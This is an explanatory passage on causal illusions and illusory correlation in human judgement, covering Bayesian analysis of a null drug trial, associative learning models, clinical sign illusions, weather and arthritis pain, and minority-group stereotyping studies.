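We can calculate how much doubt is reasonable for the 48 patients in the drug experiment, where 27 of 36 treated and 9 of 12 untreated patients recovered. The calculation is simpler than Griffiths and Tenenbaum's. If there is no link, all patients have the same chance of recovery. If there is a link, the chance for treated patients is separate from the chance for untreated patients, and the drug may help or harm. Before seeing any patients, the learner considers every recovery rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

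The calculation uses the beta function, B(x, y), which for whole numbers equals (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)!. B(37, 13) is the probability of a particular series of 36 recoveries and 12 failures, averaged over all possible recovery rates. The treated patients (27 and 9) contribute B(28, 10), and the untreated (9 and 3) contribute B(10, 4). The ratio of the two hypotheses is then

B(37, 13) / [B(28, 10) × B(10, 4)] ≈ 2.9

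The records are thus 2.9 times as probable if there is no link as if there is one. A learner who starts with even odds should now put the probability of a link at 1/(1 + 2.9), or about 25%.

So even perfect reasoning leaves considerable doubt, mostly because there are only 12 untreated patients. If their true recovery rate were 60% instead of 75%, exactly nine would still recover about 14% of the time, compared with 26% at the true rate. More patients reduce this doubt only slowly. With 288 patients in the same proportions, the ratio is about 7 to 1 against a link, which leaves a 13% belief in one. Evidence for a real effect builds up much faster. If only 3 of the 12 untreated patients had recovered, the 48 records would favour a link by about 36 to 1, and 288 records in the same proportions would favour it by more than a hundred billion to 1.

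This makes a rating of 25 defensible as an answer to "How confident are you that the drug does something?" but not to "How effective is the drug?", because the expected benefit is less than one percentage point when the learner averages over every effect they still believe possible, including harm. Yet most of the people who saw these patients chose 50 or more.

A learner who began 80% sure of a link would still be 58% sure after the 48 patients, which is closer to what people report. Many participants expect a drug or chemical to work before they see any cases, as the experiment with the 20 balls showed. This expectation can be reasonable in real life, where doctors seldom prescribe substances picked at random, but the name of an invented drug is poor grounds for being 80% sure. Someone with this expectation should also become less confident as they see more patients.

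The density effects are harder to justify with this calculation. It gives the same ratio whether 80% or 20% of patients recover, if the groups are the same size, and whether 80% or 20% take the drug, if half recover. But people's ratings rose with both the recovery rate and the share of patients who took the drug. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model could justify part of the increase with recovery rate, because it assumes that a cause under test can only raise the rate of the outcome. That assumption is natural for a drug meant to cure people, although drugs can also do harm.

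### When treated and untreated patients differ

Whichever measure they use, people can compare the two groups fairly only if other causes are equally common in both. A useless pill seems to help, for example, when mostly people with a mild illness take it. Researchers call such mixing of two possible causes *confounding*. It can even make a harmful treatment look helpful. In the following example, the drug lowers the recovery rate by ten points in patients with a mild illness and by ten points in patients with a severe one:

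| | Took the drug | Did not take it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | −0.10 |
| Severe illness | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) | 32 of 80 recovered (40%) | −0.10 |
| All patients | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) | +0.20 |

Most people who took the drug had the mild illness, so the drug appears to have caused recoveries that would have happened anyway. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

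Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001), in *Estimating causal strength*, describe a study that examined 1,314 women in the Whickham district of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1972 and again 20 years later. The smokers seemed to live longer than the non-smokers, but the smokers were younger on average. In another famous case, the graduate school of the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. The difference vanished when researchers compared women and men who had applied to the same department, because women tended to choose departments that rejected more applicants.

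Dividing the data can mislead, because with enough ways of splitting a population, one can produce almost any contingency. If women turned out to be as successful as men once the applicants were sorted by roller-skating skill, this would not clear Berkeley of discrimination, since roller skating has nothing to do with admission. People therefore need to know which third factors are themselves causes before they can decide what to hold constant, and they cannot learn this from the table of counts.

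People can allow for a second cause without being told to. In *Acting as Intuitive Scientists*, Spellman (1996) had people judge two coloured liquids that might help plants to grow. They saw one plant at a time, and plants that received one liquid sometimes tended to receive the other as well. In some problems, a liquid's overall ΔP stayed the same while its conditional ΔP, calculated with the other liquid held constant, varied. In others, the conditional ΔP stayed the same while the overall ΔP varied. People's ratings followed the conditional ΔP, so a person whose rating departs from the overall ΔP may be reasoning better than one who follows it. However, people's allowance for the other cause can be incomplete, as Rottman found when people learned about two causes over several weeks.

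Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people choose sensibly which factors to hold constant. In three experiments, participants saw the same cases but had different prior information about the causal role of a third factor. Those with reason to think it mattered judged the relation differently from those without. Judgments also depended on how much effort the cases took to process, so having the right idea about a third factor may not be enough when the cases are hard to process.

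In the usual experiment with a fictitious drug, no third factor appears in the records, but participants may suspect one. Suppose they think doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, only half of whom would have recovered without it. If 75% of these patients recovered, the drug's causal power is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, even though 75% of the healthier, untreated patients also recovered. Lovibond's participants reasoned similarly when they said the untreated patients had stronger immune systems. The inference is valid if the assumption is true, and doctors do often treat the sickest patients first.

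Experimenters can rule out this defence by telling participants that chance decided who took the drug, as Buehner and colleagues did. When their students saw all the patients at once, 47 of 50 correctly judged that neither medicine had an effect. However, the students had first answered a practice question about a trial with equal numbers of headaches in both groups, which may have shown them what to look for. When the patients appeared one at a time, after the same instructions and a similar question, about a third of the students still credited at least one useless medicine with an effect.

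## Does the illusion fade after 288 patients? Testing the theories of how it arises

A careful learner who keeps seeing patients recover equally often with and without a drug should gradually come to doubt that it works. In the Bayesian calculation, belief in a link fell from 25% after 48 patients to 13% after 288. Whether people's false belief also weakens depends on how it forms. If it grows each time a treated patient recovers, more patients should strengthen it. If people learn by correcting wrong predictions, more patients should weaken it. If they judge from the proportions they remember, the number of patients should hardly matter.

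### Food that came by the clock

The idea that coincidences alone can create a false belief goes back to B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock made food available at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner thought each bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made the next food likely to follow the same movement. This is known as accidental reinforcement. After the food stopped coming, one bird that had learned to hop from foot to foot hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly gave up. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

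Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four birds and recorded what each did in every second between feedings. In the first few sessions, three of the birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. The habit then disappeared abruptly and the birds pecked at the wall, although by Skinner's account the habit should have grown stronger, and one of the birds had never pecked in earlier sessions. Pigeons eat by pecking, so the birds seem to have been anticipating food, not repeating whatever had come before it. Turning and wing-flapping, which look more like rituals, mostly happened soon after a feeding, when no food was due. Staddon and Simmelhag accept that other habits can last a long time in this situation, so accidental reinforcement may explain some rituals, but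 it doesn't explain pecking, the usual one.

The idea also has trouble explaining the illusion in people. Participants who only watched someone else treat patients did nothing that a recovery could reward, yet their illusion was about as strong as that of participants who chose the treatments.

### Learning from wrong predictions

*A Comparator-Hypothesis Account of Biased Contingency Detection* (Vadillo and Barberia, 2018) recounts how conditioning experiments in the 1960s showed that animals connect paired events only if the first also improves the prediction of the second. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built this principle into a model in 1972, and other psychologists later applied it to human causal judgment.

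In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each event has an *associative strength*, a number for how strongly it has come to predict the outcome. The prediction for a patient is the sum of the strengths of everything present. The result then changes each of those strengths:

change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what was predicted)

Recovery counts as 1 and continued illness as 0. The learning rate is higher for more noticeable events. Besides the drug, the model includes the *context*, which is everything present for every patient, such as the hospital and the illness itself. The context's strength therefore changes with every patient, while the drug's strength changes only when a patient takes the drug.

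Suppose the learning rate is 0.24 for the drug and 0.08 for the context, and both associative strengths start at zero. The table shows the first four patients.

| Patient | Predicted | What happened | Drug's strength afterward | Context's strength afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treated, recovers | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2. Treated, recovers | 0.32 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 3. Treated, still ill | 0.54 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
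| 4. Untreated, recovers | 0.09 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first recovery is completely unexpected, so it has the largest effect. The second is partly expected, so it adds less. The third patient's failure to recover lowers both strengths. After three patients, the drug has gained three times as much strength as the context because its learning rate is three times as high. The fourth patient is the first to recover without the drug, but this raises only the context's strength.

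The correction comes later, as untreated patients keep recovering and the context's strength rises. This also raises the prediction for treated patients, for whom both the context and the drug are present. They then recover less often than predicted, and the drug's strength falls. If 75% of all patients recover, the strengths settle at 0.75 for the context and zero for the drug. At that point, each treated patient who recovers raises the drug's strength by 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, and each who doesn't lowers it by 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18. These changes cancel out because three treated patients recover for every one who doesn't.

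The model therefore predicts an illusion that grows quickly and then fades. For patients who arrive in random order, one can calculate the drug's average strength at any point. These are the results for four null contingencies, with the same learning rates as before:

| Share who took the drug | Share who recovered | Peak (after about 11 or 12 patients) | After 48 patients | After 288 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
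| 75% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

In the model, as in people, the illusion is strongest when treatment and recovery are both frequent. Frequent recovery makes early surprises more likely to be pleasant, and frequent treatment leaves fewer untreated patients to correct the error. Because such a simple model reproduced both density effects, many researchers saw the illusion as a stage in learning that people would pass through if the experiment went on long enough.

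### Six times as many patients

Most experiments show participants at most 100 patients. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, showed 288 to each of 150 psychology students in Barcelona. Every block of 48 had the same counts that Torres and colleagues used, and 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. Half of the students rated the drug once, after the last patient, and the others rated it after every block. With each rating, students also estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it.

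The number of patients made no difference by itself. Students who were first asked after all 288 patients gave an average rating of 55 out of 100, almost the same as the other group gave after only 48. The data were 5.4 times more probable if the length of training had no effect than if it had one. This is moderate evidence that it had none, and it goes against the model, which puts the drug's strength close to zero after 288 patients.

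The model could still account for this result if people learned more slowly. With learning rates ten times lower, the drug's average strength would be 0.37 after 48 patients and 0.38 after 288, so comparing those two points would show almost no change. But it would rise to 0.46 at around the 120th patient before falling again. The students who gave repeated ratings instead lowered them over the session, although answering the questions may itself have influenced their ratings.

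Those students ended with an average rating of 44, about 11 points below the others, who had seen exactly the same number of patients. They had also narrowed the gap between their two estimates:

| Group | Rating after 288 patients | Estimated recoveries per 100 with the drug | Estimated recoveries per 100 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the drug once | 55 | 72 | 58 |
| Rated the drug six times | 44 | 69 | 62 |

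The correct estimate was 75 in all four cases. Both groups mainly underestimated how often untreated patients recovered. The students who gave repeated estimates raised this one from block to block, while their estimate for treated patients stayed much the same. Barberia and colleagues think the questions drew their attention to the untreated patients, whom they might otherwise have neglected. Two earlier experiments on illusory correlation fit this explanation, since the illusion faded in the one where people gave ratings every few trials and persisted in the one where they gave ratings only at the end.

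The evidence that repeated questions helped is weaker than the evidence that length alone had no effect. The final ratings of the two groups were only 2.9 times more probable if the groups differed than if they did not. Since the students always answered the three questions together, the experiment can't show whether they benefited from rating the drug repeatedly or from having to think about what happens without it.

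The students also predicted whether each patient would recover, and these predictions did change with longer training. During their first 48 patients, the students in the repeated-ratings group predicted recovery for 82% of those who took the drug and 50% of those who didn't. During the last 48, the students in the other group predicted it for 86% and 73%. The difference shrank from 32 points to 13, as the model predicts, but this may come from better guessing and not from less faith in the drug. Someone who thinks that more than half of patients recover either way will guess correctly most often by always predicting recovery. The students in the second group believed that 72% recovered with the drug and 58% without it, so predicting recovery for every patient was their best strategy.

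If longer experience does not correct the illusion, people who take a useless remedy can't count on finding out for themselves. Even if the model were right, they would need a very long time, since someone with two colds a year would take 144 years to have 288 of them. In two earlier experiments where participants decided whom to treat, the illusion was if anything stronger after 100 patients than after 50. Participants had tended to treat a larger share of patients as they went on, which made the evidence they saw more misleading.

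### Persistent and adjusting learners

A slight decline in the average can hide people who change a lot and others who don't change at all. García-Arch and colleagues therefore returned to the 75 students who had rated the drug six times and used a computer program to group them by how their ratings changed over time. Two groups fitted the data best. The *persistent* group started with high ratings and kept them, while the *adjusting* group started lower and went down steadily. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new students and, in a preregistered study, with 300 people representative of the British population in age, sex and ethnicity.

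| Study | Patients seen | Persistent | Adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original students, re-analysed | 288 | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Replication | 144 | 70.7% | 29.3% |
| Preregistered British study | 144 | 77% | 23% |

In the British study, both groups gave similar estimates of the recovery rate with the drug, but the adjusting group's estimate for untreated patients was 19 points higher, and so closer to the truth. The groups also used their estimates differently. Each additional point in the estimated recovery rate without the drug went with a rating 0.68 points lower in the adjusting group, but only 0.14 points lower in the persistent group.

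The same people then chose whether to give the drug to each of 48 further patients, 36 of whom recovered whether or not they got it. On average, persistent people treated 71% of these patients and adjusting people treated 40%. Three-quarters of the patients in the long earlier series had taken the drug, so people could learn more from untreated patients, and the adjusting group's choices were more informative. Persistent people thus underestimated recovery without the drug, gave it little weight, and then passed up chances to learn more about it.

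It is less clear that people fall into two distinct groups. The program chose the number of groups by comparing the differences between groups with the differences within them. This measure requires at least two groups, so the program would have divided people even if they varied along a single range. The split also mostly separates people who gave high ratings from people who gave low ones. In the British study, group membership accounted for 69% of the variation in people's average ratings, but the two groups' different trends accounted for less than 4% of the changes over time. The replications therefore show that people who start out sceptical tend to become more so, whether or not there is a sharp boundary between the groups.

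The share of people who adjusted was highest in the longest experiment. García-Arch and colleagues suggest that persistent people may just be slower learners, some of whom would have adjusted after seeing more patients. If so, part of the Rescorla–Wagner model would still hold. But the samples also differed in other ways, and the British participants worked online, where some may have paid little attention. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to shorter or longer training.

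### Remembered proportions

A different explanation is that people remember roughly how often things happened and reason from that when somebody asks. In one such account, they calculate something like ΔP but give less weight to the recovery rate of untreated patients. If they count that rate at 40% of its value, they will rate the drug at 75 − 0.4 × 75 = 45 when 75% of patients recover with or without it. They will give the same rating after 48 patients as after 288, because the proportions are the same. Rules that compare confirming with disconfirming cases, and give most weight to cell a, also produce the same rating at both points.

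These accounts easily explain Barberia's main result. They can also describe the difference between persistent and adjusting people, and the effect of repeated questions if we assume that the questions raise the weight of the untreated patients. But they get the weights from the ratings they are meant to explain, so they leave open why people give untreated patients so little weight. People may not calculate this way, since the telegraph-key students' ratings and probability estimates were wrong in different ways. García-Arch and colleagues also point out that people could form an impression of the drug first and then derive their estimates from it.

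Some evidence suggests that part of the illusion arises while people are still watching the cases. In *The role of cue information in the outcome-density effect* (Musca, Vadillo and colleagues, 2010), information about the possible cause either stayed on screen when the outcome appeared or had already disappeared. Frequent outcomes raised ratings more when both were visible. If frequent outcomes only made people readier to say "yes, it works" at the end, as the signal detection account proposes, this change to the display during learning should not have mattered much.

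Their simulations supported the same conclusion. They trained two artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. The network that learned only to predict the outcome estimated the null contingency correctly. The network that also had to reproduce the information about the cause showed the outcome-density effect. Musca and colleagues had looked for an alternative to the Rescorla–Wagner model because it can't produce two kinds of result. In some experiments, the illusion persisted or even grew with training. In others, people judged that a cause prevented a rare outcome although the contingency was null. In the model, the average strength of a useless drug never falls below zero.

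Vadillo and Barberia consider another model of learning, the *comparator hypothesis*, which the psychologists Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel proposed in 1988. In this model, people do learn from mere coincidences and correct for them only when they respond, by comparing how strongly the drug brings recovery to mind directly with how strongly it does so through the context. In simulations, the model's responses were higher when recovery was frequent. Frequent treatment also raised responses early in training but lowered them later, a reversal that the Rescorla–Wagner model doesn't predict. A re-analysis of Blanco, Matute and Vadillo's 2013 experiments found signs of such a reversal in some conditions, in people's predictions for each trial but not in their final ratings. Across 20 experimental conditions, the two models fitted the data about equally well, so these experiments don't show which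 is better.

### One process or two

Several researchers explained such disagreements between measures by proposing two separate processes. One might track fairly accurately how often the outcome follows the cause and guide predictions, while the other might turn this knowledge into a causal judgment and be easily misled by coincidences. If so, the density effects should appear in causal ratings but not in predictions. This sometimes happens. For example, when patients' improvement was a matter of degree, the outcome-density effect appeared only in ratings.

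Vadillo and colleagues (2016), in *Single- and Dual-Process Models of Biased Contingency Detection*, reviewed the evidence for such differences. Some were hard to replicate or did not carry over to other experiments, and others were caused by the experimental method. They concluded that support for two processes was "scarce and inconclusive".

The students' yes-or-no predictions show how a method can produce a difference of this kind. Someone who believes a drug raises recovery from 58% to 72%, and who predicts the more likely outcome for each patient, will say "yes" every time. If they believe it raises recovery from 18% to 32%, they will say "no" every time. An experimenter who looks only at the predictions will find no illusion in either case. Their causal ratings could still reveal what they believe, and could differ between the two cases. The same beliefs would then produce a density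 effect in the ratings but not in the predictions.

The weak link that Blanco and colleagues found between intuitive thinking and the illusion does not settle the matter either. It could reflect a fast, intuitive process prevailing over a slow, reflective one, but it would also appear if everybody judged in the same way and intuitive people merely gave less weight to the untreated patients. García-Arch and colleagues make a similar point about their two groups. Different weights are enough to explain why some people adjust and others persist, without assuming that their minds work in different ways.

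## Clinicians, arthritis patients and minority groups: correlations that are not in the data

Outside the laboratory, people often have opinions about a relation before they see any cases, unlike the people who rated an invented drug. Loren Chapman showed in 1967 that such opinions can distort what people see. He presented pairs of words, one on the left and one on the right, and showed every possible pair equally often. People thought that "eggs" had accompanied "bacon" 47% of the time, when the true figure was 33%. They also overestimated how often the two longest words, "blossoms" and "notebook", had appeared together.

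Chapman called this error *illusory correlation*. His two results have different causes. Expectation can explain the error with bacon and eggs, because most people associate the two. People don't expect blossoms to come with notebooks, but both words are long, and long words were rare in the list. Psychologists went on to study both expectation and frequency as sources of illusory correlation.

### What clinicians saw in drawings and inkblots

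In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a human figure and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's problems in it. Many clinicians trusted these signs because they had seen them confirmed in their own practice, although research gave them little support. According to the encyclopedia entry *Illusory Correlation* (2021), Chapman thought the error was especially important in clinical work.

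Loren and Jean Chapman (1967) asked clinical psychologists which features of a patient's drawing went with which symptoms. The psychologists linked a large or emphasized head with worries about intelligence, for example, and unusual eyes with suspicion of others. The Chapmans then showed untrained students drawings, each with statements about the symptoms of the patient who had supposedly drawn it. They had arranged the pairs so that drawings and symptoms were unrelated, but the students reported much the same links as the psychologists.

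Students still made the error after seeing the drawings repeatedly. When the Chapmans made a feature less common among patients with the "matching" symptom, the error shrank but did not disappear. A psychologist could therefore see many patients and still take a feature as a sign of a symptom when patients with that symptom show it less often.

In a 1969 study of the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots, the Chapmans asked clinicians which answers suggested that a man was homosexual. American psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a disorder. Most clinicians named answers that seemed to fit, such as women's clothing, although research had found that these were worthless as signs. They rarely mentioned the few answers that research did support, such as a monster in one particular blot, which have no obvious connection with homosexuality. Students given made-up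 records also "found" the popular signs. They tended to overlook the less obvious ones even when the records contained a real link, so expecting one relation can also make people miss another.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, used a similar design to study why people still believe that handwriting reveals personality. They paired handwriting samples at random with invented personality profiles, and people who knew nothing about graphology saw links between features and traits that seemed related in meaning, such as bold writing and an aggressive character. In a second experiment, they built in nearly perfect relations that either matched or contradicted these expectations, and the expectations still influenced what people saw.

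The Chapmans asked students what they had observed in the materials, so students who answered from their expectations were wrong about the drawings, whatever is true of patients in general. Relying on prior beliefs, as a Bayesian learner does, can be reasonable when the question is whether suspicious people draw unusual eyes, because a hundred drawings need not outweigh everything else one knows.

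### Arthritis pain and the weather

Doctors and patients have connected joint pain with the weather since at least the time of Hippocrates. The Los Angeles Times' *The Rain in Spain Is Not Related to Your Pain* (1996) reports a test of this belief by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky. They followed 18 arthritis patients, 17 of whom believed that the weather affected their pain. Twice a month for 15 months, the patients recorded their pain and physicians measured joint tenderness and function. Redelmeier and Tversky found no relationship between any of these measures and the local weather.

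They then showed 97 college students pairs of graphs. One graph in each pair supposedly showed a patient's daily pain for a month, and the other the barometric pressure on the same days. In fact, a computer had chosen all the numbers at random. In two of the four tests, students saw a strong correlation. Poor memory cannot explain this, since both graphs were in front of them.

Redelmeier and Tversky thought that patients who rely on memory notice the weather when they are in pain and ignore it when they are not. Such a patient collects cases for cells a and c of the table (painful days with and without bad weather) but few for b and d (pain-free days). Twenty years later, Redelmeier told PBS that people "seize on times that support their ideas" and neglect or misread the others.

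A study of 18 patients with about 30 records each can detect a strong link but could easily miss a weak one. Dixon, Beukenhorst and colleagues (2019), in *How the weather affects the pain of citizen scientists using a smartphone app*, analysed daily reports from 2,658 people in the United Kingdom with long-term pain, mostly from arthritis. An app recorded their locations so that the researchers could look up the local weather. For each person, the researchers compared days when pain had risen by at least two points on a five-point scale with other days in the same month.

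The odds of a jump were 12% higher when relative humidity was one standard deviation (about 9 percentage points) higher. They were 4% higher when wind speed was one standard deviation higher, and 4% lower when atmospheric pressure was one standard deviation higher. Temperature and rainfall made no reliable difference, although participants blamed cold and rain most often.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that their study supports people who believe in a link between weather and pain, but the support is limited. The worst combination of weather raised the odds of a jump in pain by just over 20% compared with an average day. Between 1% and 6% of participants had such a jump on any given day. Someone who has one on 4% of days would expect about 15 in a year of average weather, and about 17 if every day had the worst weather. No patient could notice that difference without careful records, yet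 participants rated their belief in the link at a median of 8 out of 10 before the study started.

The participants also knew the weather when they reported their pain, so their beliefs may have influenced their reports. The link with air pressure appeared only among those who believed strongly in it beforehand. But the link with humidity appeared among everyone, and if beliefs had shaped the reports, Dixon and colleagues should also have found links with cold and rain, but they did not.

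An average can also hide a few people who are sensitive to the weather. According to the review *Climate Change and Air Pollution-Related Health Effects on Pain*, a later analysis of data from the same app estimated that about 1 in 10 patients were sensitive to temperature and 1 in 25 to humidity. Some patients may therefore be right about their own pain, but far fewer than the three-quarters of people with arthritis who think the weather affects them.

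Jena, Olenski and colleagues (2017), in *Association between rainfall and diagnoses of joint or back pain*, studied 11.7 million doctor visits by older Americans. According to Harvard Health's *Does weather affect arthritis pain?*, they found no connection between rain and visits for joint or back pain. Visits are a crude measure, however, because many people book them in advance and few would see a doctor because their pain was slightly worse that day.

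### The same record for two groups

Weather and pain are at least familiar. David Hamilton and Robert Gifford (1976) showed that people can also form an illusory correlation about groups they have never heard of. Participants read 39 statements, each describing something that a member of group A or group B had done. Here is how the statements were distributed, with the average estimates that participants gave afterward:

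| | Desirable | Undesirable | Actual share desirable | Estimated share desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 18 | 8 | 69% | 66% |
| **Group B** | 9 | 4 | 69% | 56% |

The two groups behaved equally well, but participants thought worse of the smaller one. In a second experiment, both groups behaved badly more often than well, and participants thought better of the smaller one. Participants associated the smaller group with whichever kind of behaviour was rarer, so hostility to minorities alone does not explain the results.

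Hamilton and Gifford suggested that prejudice could arise in this way. Most people meet members of a minority less often than members of the majority, and bad behaviour is less common than good. Even someone with no prejudice to begin with could therefore come to associate the minority with bad behaviour.

The data resemble those for the useless drug, with membership of group A in place of taking the drug and good behaviour in place of recovery. Most records describe members of group A, and good behaviour is common but equally so in both groups. People still judge group A more favourably, as they did the drug.

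Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, measured the strength of illusory correlation in large preregistered experiments. Participants read 24 statements about one invented group and 12 about another. For some participants, two-thirds of each group's behaviour was desirable, and for others two-thirds was undesirable. The analysis included 1,535 people in the first experiment and 1,432 in the second. When most behaviour was desirable, participants rated the larger group more favourably, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. When most was undesirable, they rated the smaller group more favourably, by 0.11 and 0.18, though the 0.11 difference could be due to chance. The effect exists but is small for something that many social psychologists consider a major source of stereotypes.

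The same participants also estimated how many of the statements about each group had been positive, and these estimates did not show the usual effect. Whether positive or negative behaviour was more common, they estimated a lower share of positive statements for the larger group. Van Dessel and colleagues suspected that some participants had not taken the groups' different sizes into account. Suppose 16 of 24 statements about the larger group were positive, and 8 of 12 about the smaller group. Someone who recalls 14 and 8 positive statements will seem to think worse of the larger group (58% against 67%), although they may only have underestimated a large number.

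### Do rare combinations stand out?

Hamilton and Gifford explained this by proposing that rare events attract attention. Only 4 of the 39 statements described bad behaviour by a member of group B, which made it the rarest combination. If people noticed and remembered these statements better than the others, they would overestimate how common they were. This *distinctiveness* account would also explain why Chapman's participants overestimated how often "blossoms" was paired with "notebook".

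*New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) describes early evidence that rare combinations of group and behaviour are easier to remember. People recalled more of them than of the other combinations, and were quicker to assign the behaviours in them to the right group. But a person who already thinks badly of group B will tend to assign bad behaviour to it, and will often be right by luck.

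Suppose someone remembers the group for 30% of the statements of each kind and guesses it for the rest. When guessing, they say "B" for half of the undesirable behaviours and 30% of the desirable ones. They will assign 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of B's undesirable behaviours correctly, but only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of its desirable ones. They seem to remember the rare combination better, although they remember all combinations equally well.

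Researchers can separate memory from guessing by mixing in statements that participants have not seen. They ask which statements are old and which group each old one described, and fit a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Bott reports that several such experiments found no better memory for the minority's rare behaviours. But people who had forgotten who did something good tended to guess that it was a member of the majority.

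A 2013 experiment by Van Rooy and colleagues is even harder to explain by distinctiveness. They described four groups of different sizes. The smallest was described by only two statements, both about good behaviour, so there was no bad behaviour to remember. Participants still estimated the chance of bad behaviour in that group at 38%.

If people form a false belief while they read and store it in memory, it should influence their quick, automatic reactions. Van Dessel and colleagues tested this with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort names and words when a group shares a response key with pleasant or unpleasant words. People reacted more favourably to the larger group whether its behaviour was mostly good or mostly bad, probably because they had seen it more often. Two other quick measures did not show the illusory correlation either. The researchers therefore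 think that it arises when people work out an answer, not while they are reading. The quick measures may have been too insensitive to detect such a small effect, although the Implicit Association Test did detect the preference for the more familiar group.

### Fewer statements about the smaller group

Klaus Fiedler proposed another explanation, called *information loss*. People see twice as many statements about group A as about group B, so they learn more fully that A mostly behaves well. Their estimate of how often B behaves well stays closer to 50%, where someone with no information might start.

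In *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, Costello and Watts (2019) argue that a good statistician would make the same judgment. Suppose that a rare trait appears in none of 2 people from one town and in none of 20 people from another. Concluding that it is equally common in both towns would be foolish. If a quarter of each town's population had the trait, a sample of 2 would contain nobody with it 56% of the time, but a sample of 20 would do so only 0.3% of the time. The small sample is therefore much weaker evidence that the trait is rare.

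The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude in such cases. If an event has happened k times in N observations, and every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of its probability is

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

This *rule of succession* is equivalent to adding two imaginary observations, one of each kind. It gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for group A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for group B. The imaginary observations pull the smaller sample further towards 50%, so the statistician also rates B slightly lower.

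The difference is only 1.2 percentage points, however, whereas Hamilton and Gifford's participants saw a difference of 10. Costello and Watts suggest that people also forget many statements at random, which makes both samples smaller. In their illustration, people forget 80% of what they read. The table shows the average estimates this gives for Hamilton and Gifford's statements:

| Estimated share of desirable behaviour | Group A | Group B | Difference |
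|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the statements | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Rule of succession | 68% | 67% | 1 |
| Rule of succession after forgetting 80% | 63% | 60% | 3 |
| Participants | 66% | 56% | 10 |

Even with so much forgetting, the rule accounts for only about a third of the effect. It also justifies different answers for A and B only when the question is about each group as a whole. Costello and Watts acknowledge that if the question is how often members of B behaved badly in the statements, the right answer is the same percentage as for A.

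The statistician's argument also depends on people starting with no idea how strangers behave, whereas most people expect others to behave well most of the time. If a participant's initial expectation is worth ten imaginary statements, nine of them desirable, the estimates become 27/36, or 75%, for group A and 18/23, or 78%, for group B. This participant should think slightly better of the smaller group, because its few bad acts do less to change a good opinion of it.

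Some experiments support the more general point that small samples matter. Fiedler and Armbruster (1994) found that splitting the groups into subgroups made the effect stronger. But Weigl, Mecklinger and Rosburg (2018), in *Illusory correlations despite equated category frequencies*, found the error even when the categories were equally frequent, which a theory based on unequal samples does not predict.

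If people merely needed more statements to learn about the smaller group, the error should also disappear with enough of them. It disappeared in only one of the two older experiments that Barberia and colleagues compared with their own. In Weigl's 2023 conference report, *Illusory correlations on the long run*, the error remained after extended learning.

### Matching the frequent with the frequent

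Fiedler later proposed that people may judge the groups without using the combinations of group and behaviour. They notice that most statements are about group A and most behaviour is good, and infer that the two go together. The rare group then seems to go with the rare behaviour. Fiedler and his colleagues call this a *pseudocontingency*, an association that people infer from how often each feature occurs separately.

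Hamilton and Gifford's statements cannot distinguish this account from information loss, because both predict that people will prefer group A. Bott describes experiments in which they make opposite predictions. These are the statements about one town in such a design:

| | Desirable | Undesirable | Share desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| **Group B** | 6 | 0 | 100% |

All of group B's recorded behaviour is good, and the rule of succession still gives B the higher probability of good behaviour, 88% against 65% for A. But A is the more common group and good behaviour is the more common kind, so a pseudocontingency favours A. In several such experiments, participants rated A higher. They have sometimes also estimated that less than 50% of the smaller group's behaviour was of the common kind, which a mere pull towards 50% would not produce.

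In *Illusory correlations revisited*, Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) had participants read descriptions of good and bad behaviour and guess whether each came from the larger or the smaller group. In one experiment, participants received no feedback on their guesses. They knew only that one group was larger, and could see which kind of behaviour was more common. They still associated the common behaviour with the larger group, both in their guesses and in their final judgments. Nothing in the task linked either group with any behaviour, so they could not have misremembered or incompletely learned such a link.

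In the other experiments, participants did learn the correct group. The illusion was stronger among people with a smaller *working memory*, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time, and when participants had to do a second task. Keeping track of four combinations takes more effort than noticing two general tendencies, so people may rely on the tendencies when they have less capacity available.

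This shortcut is less foolish than it sounds. The totals for each feature limit what the combinations can be. In the town above, 18 of the 24 statements concern group A and 18 describe good behaviour. Only seven tables fit these totals:

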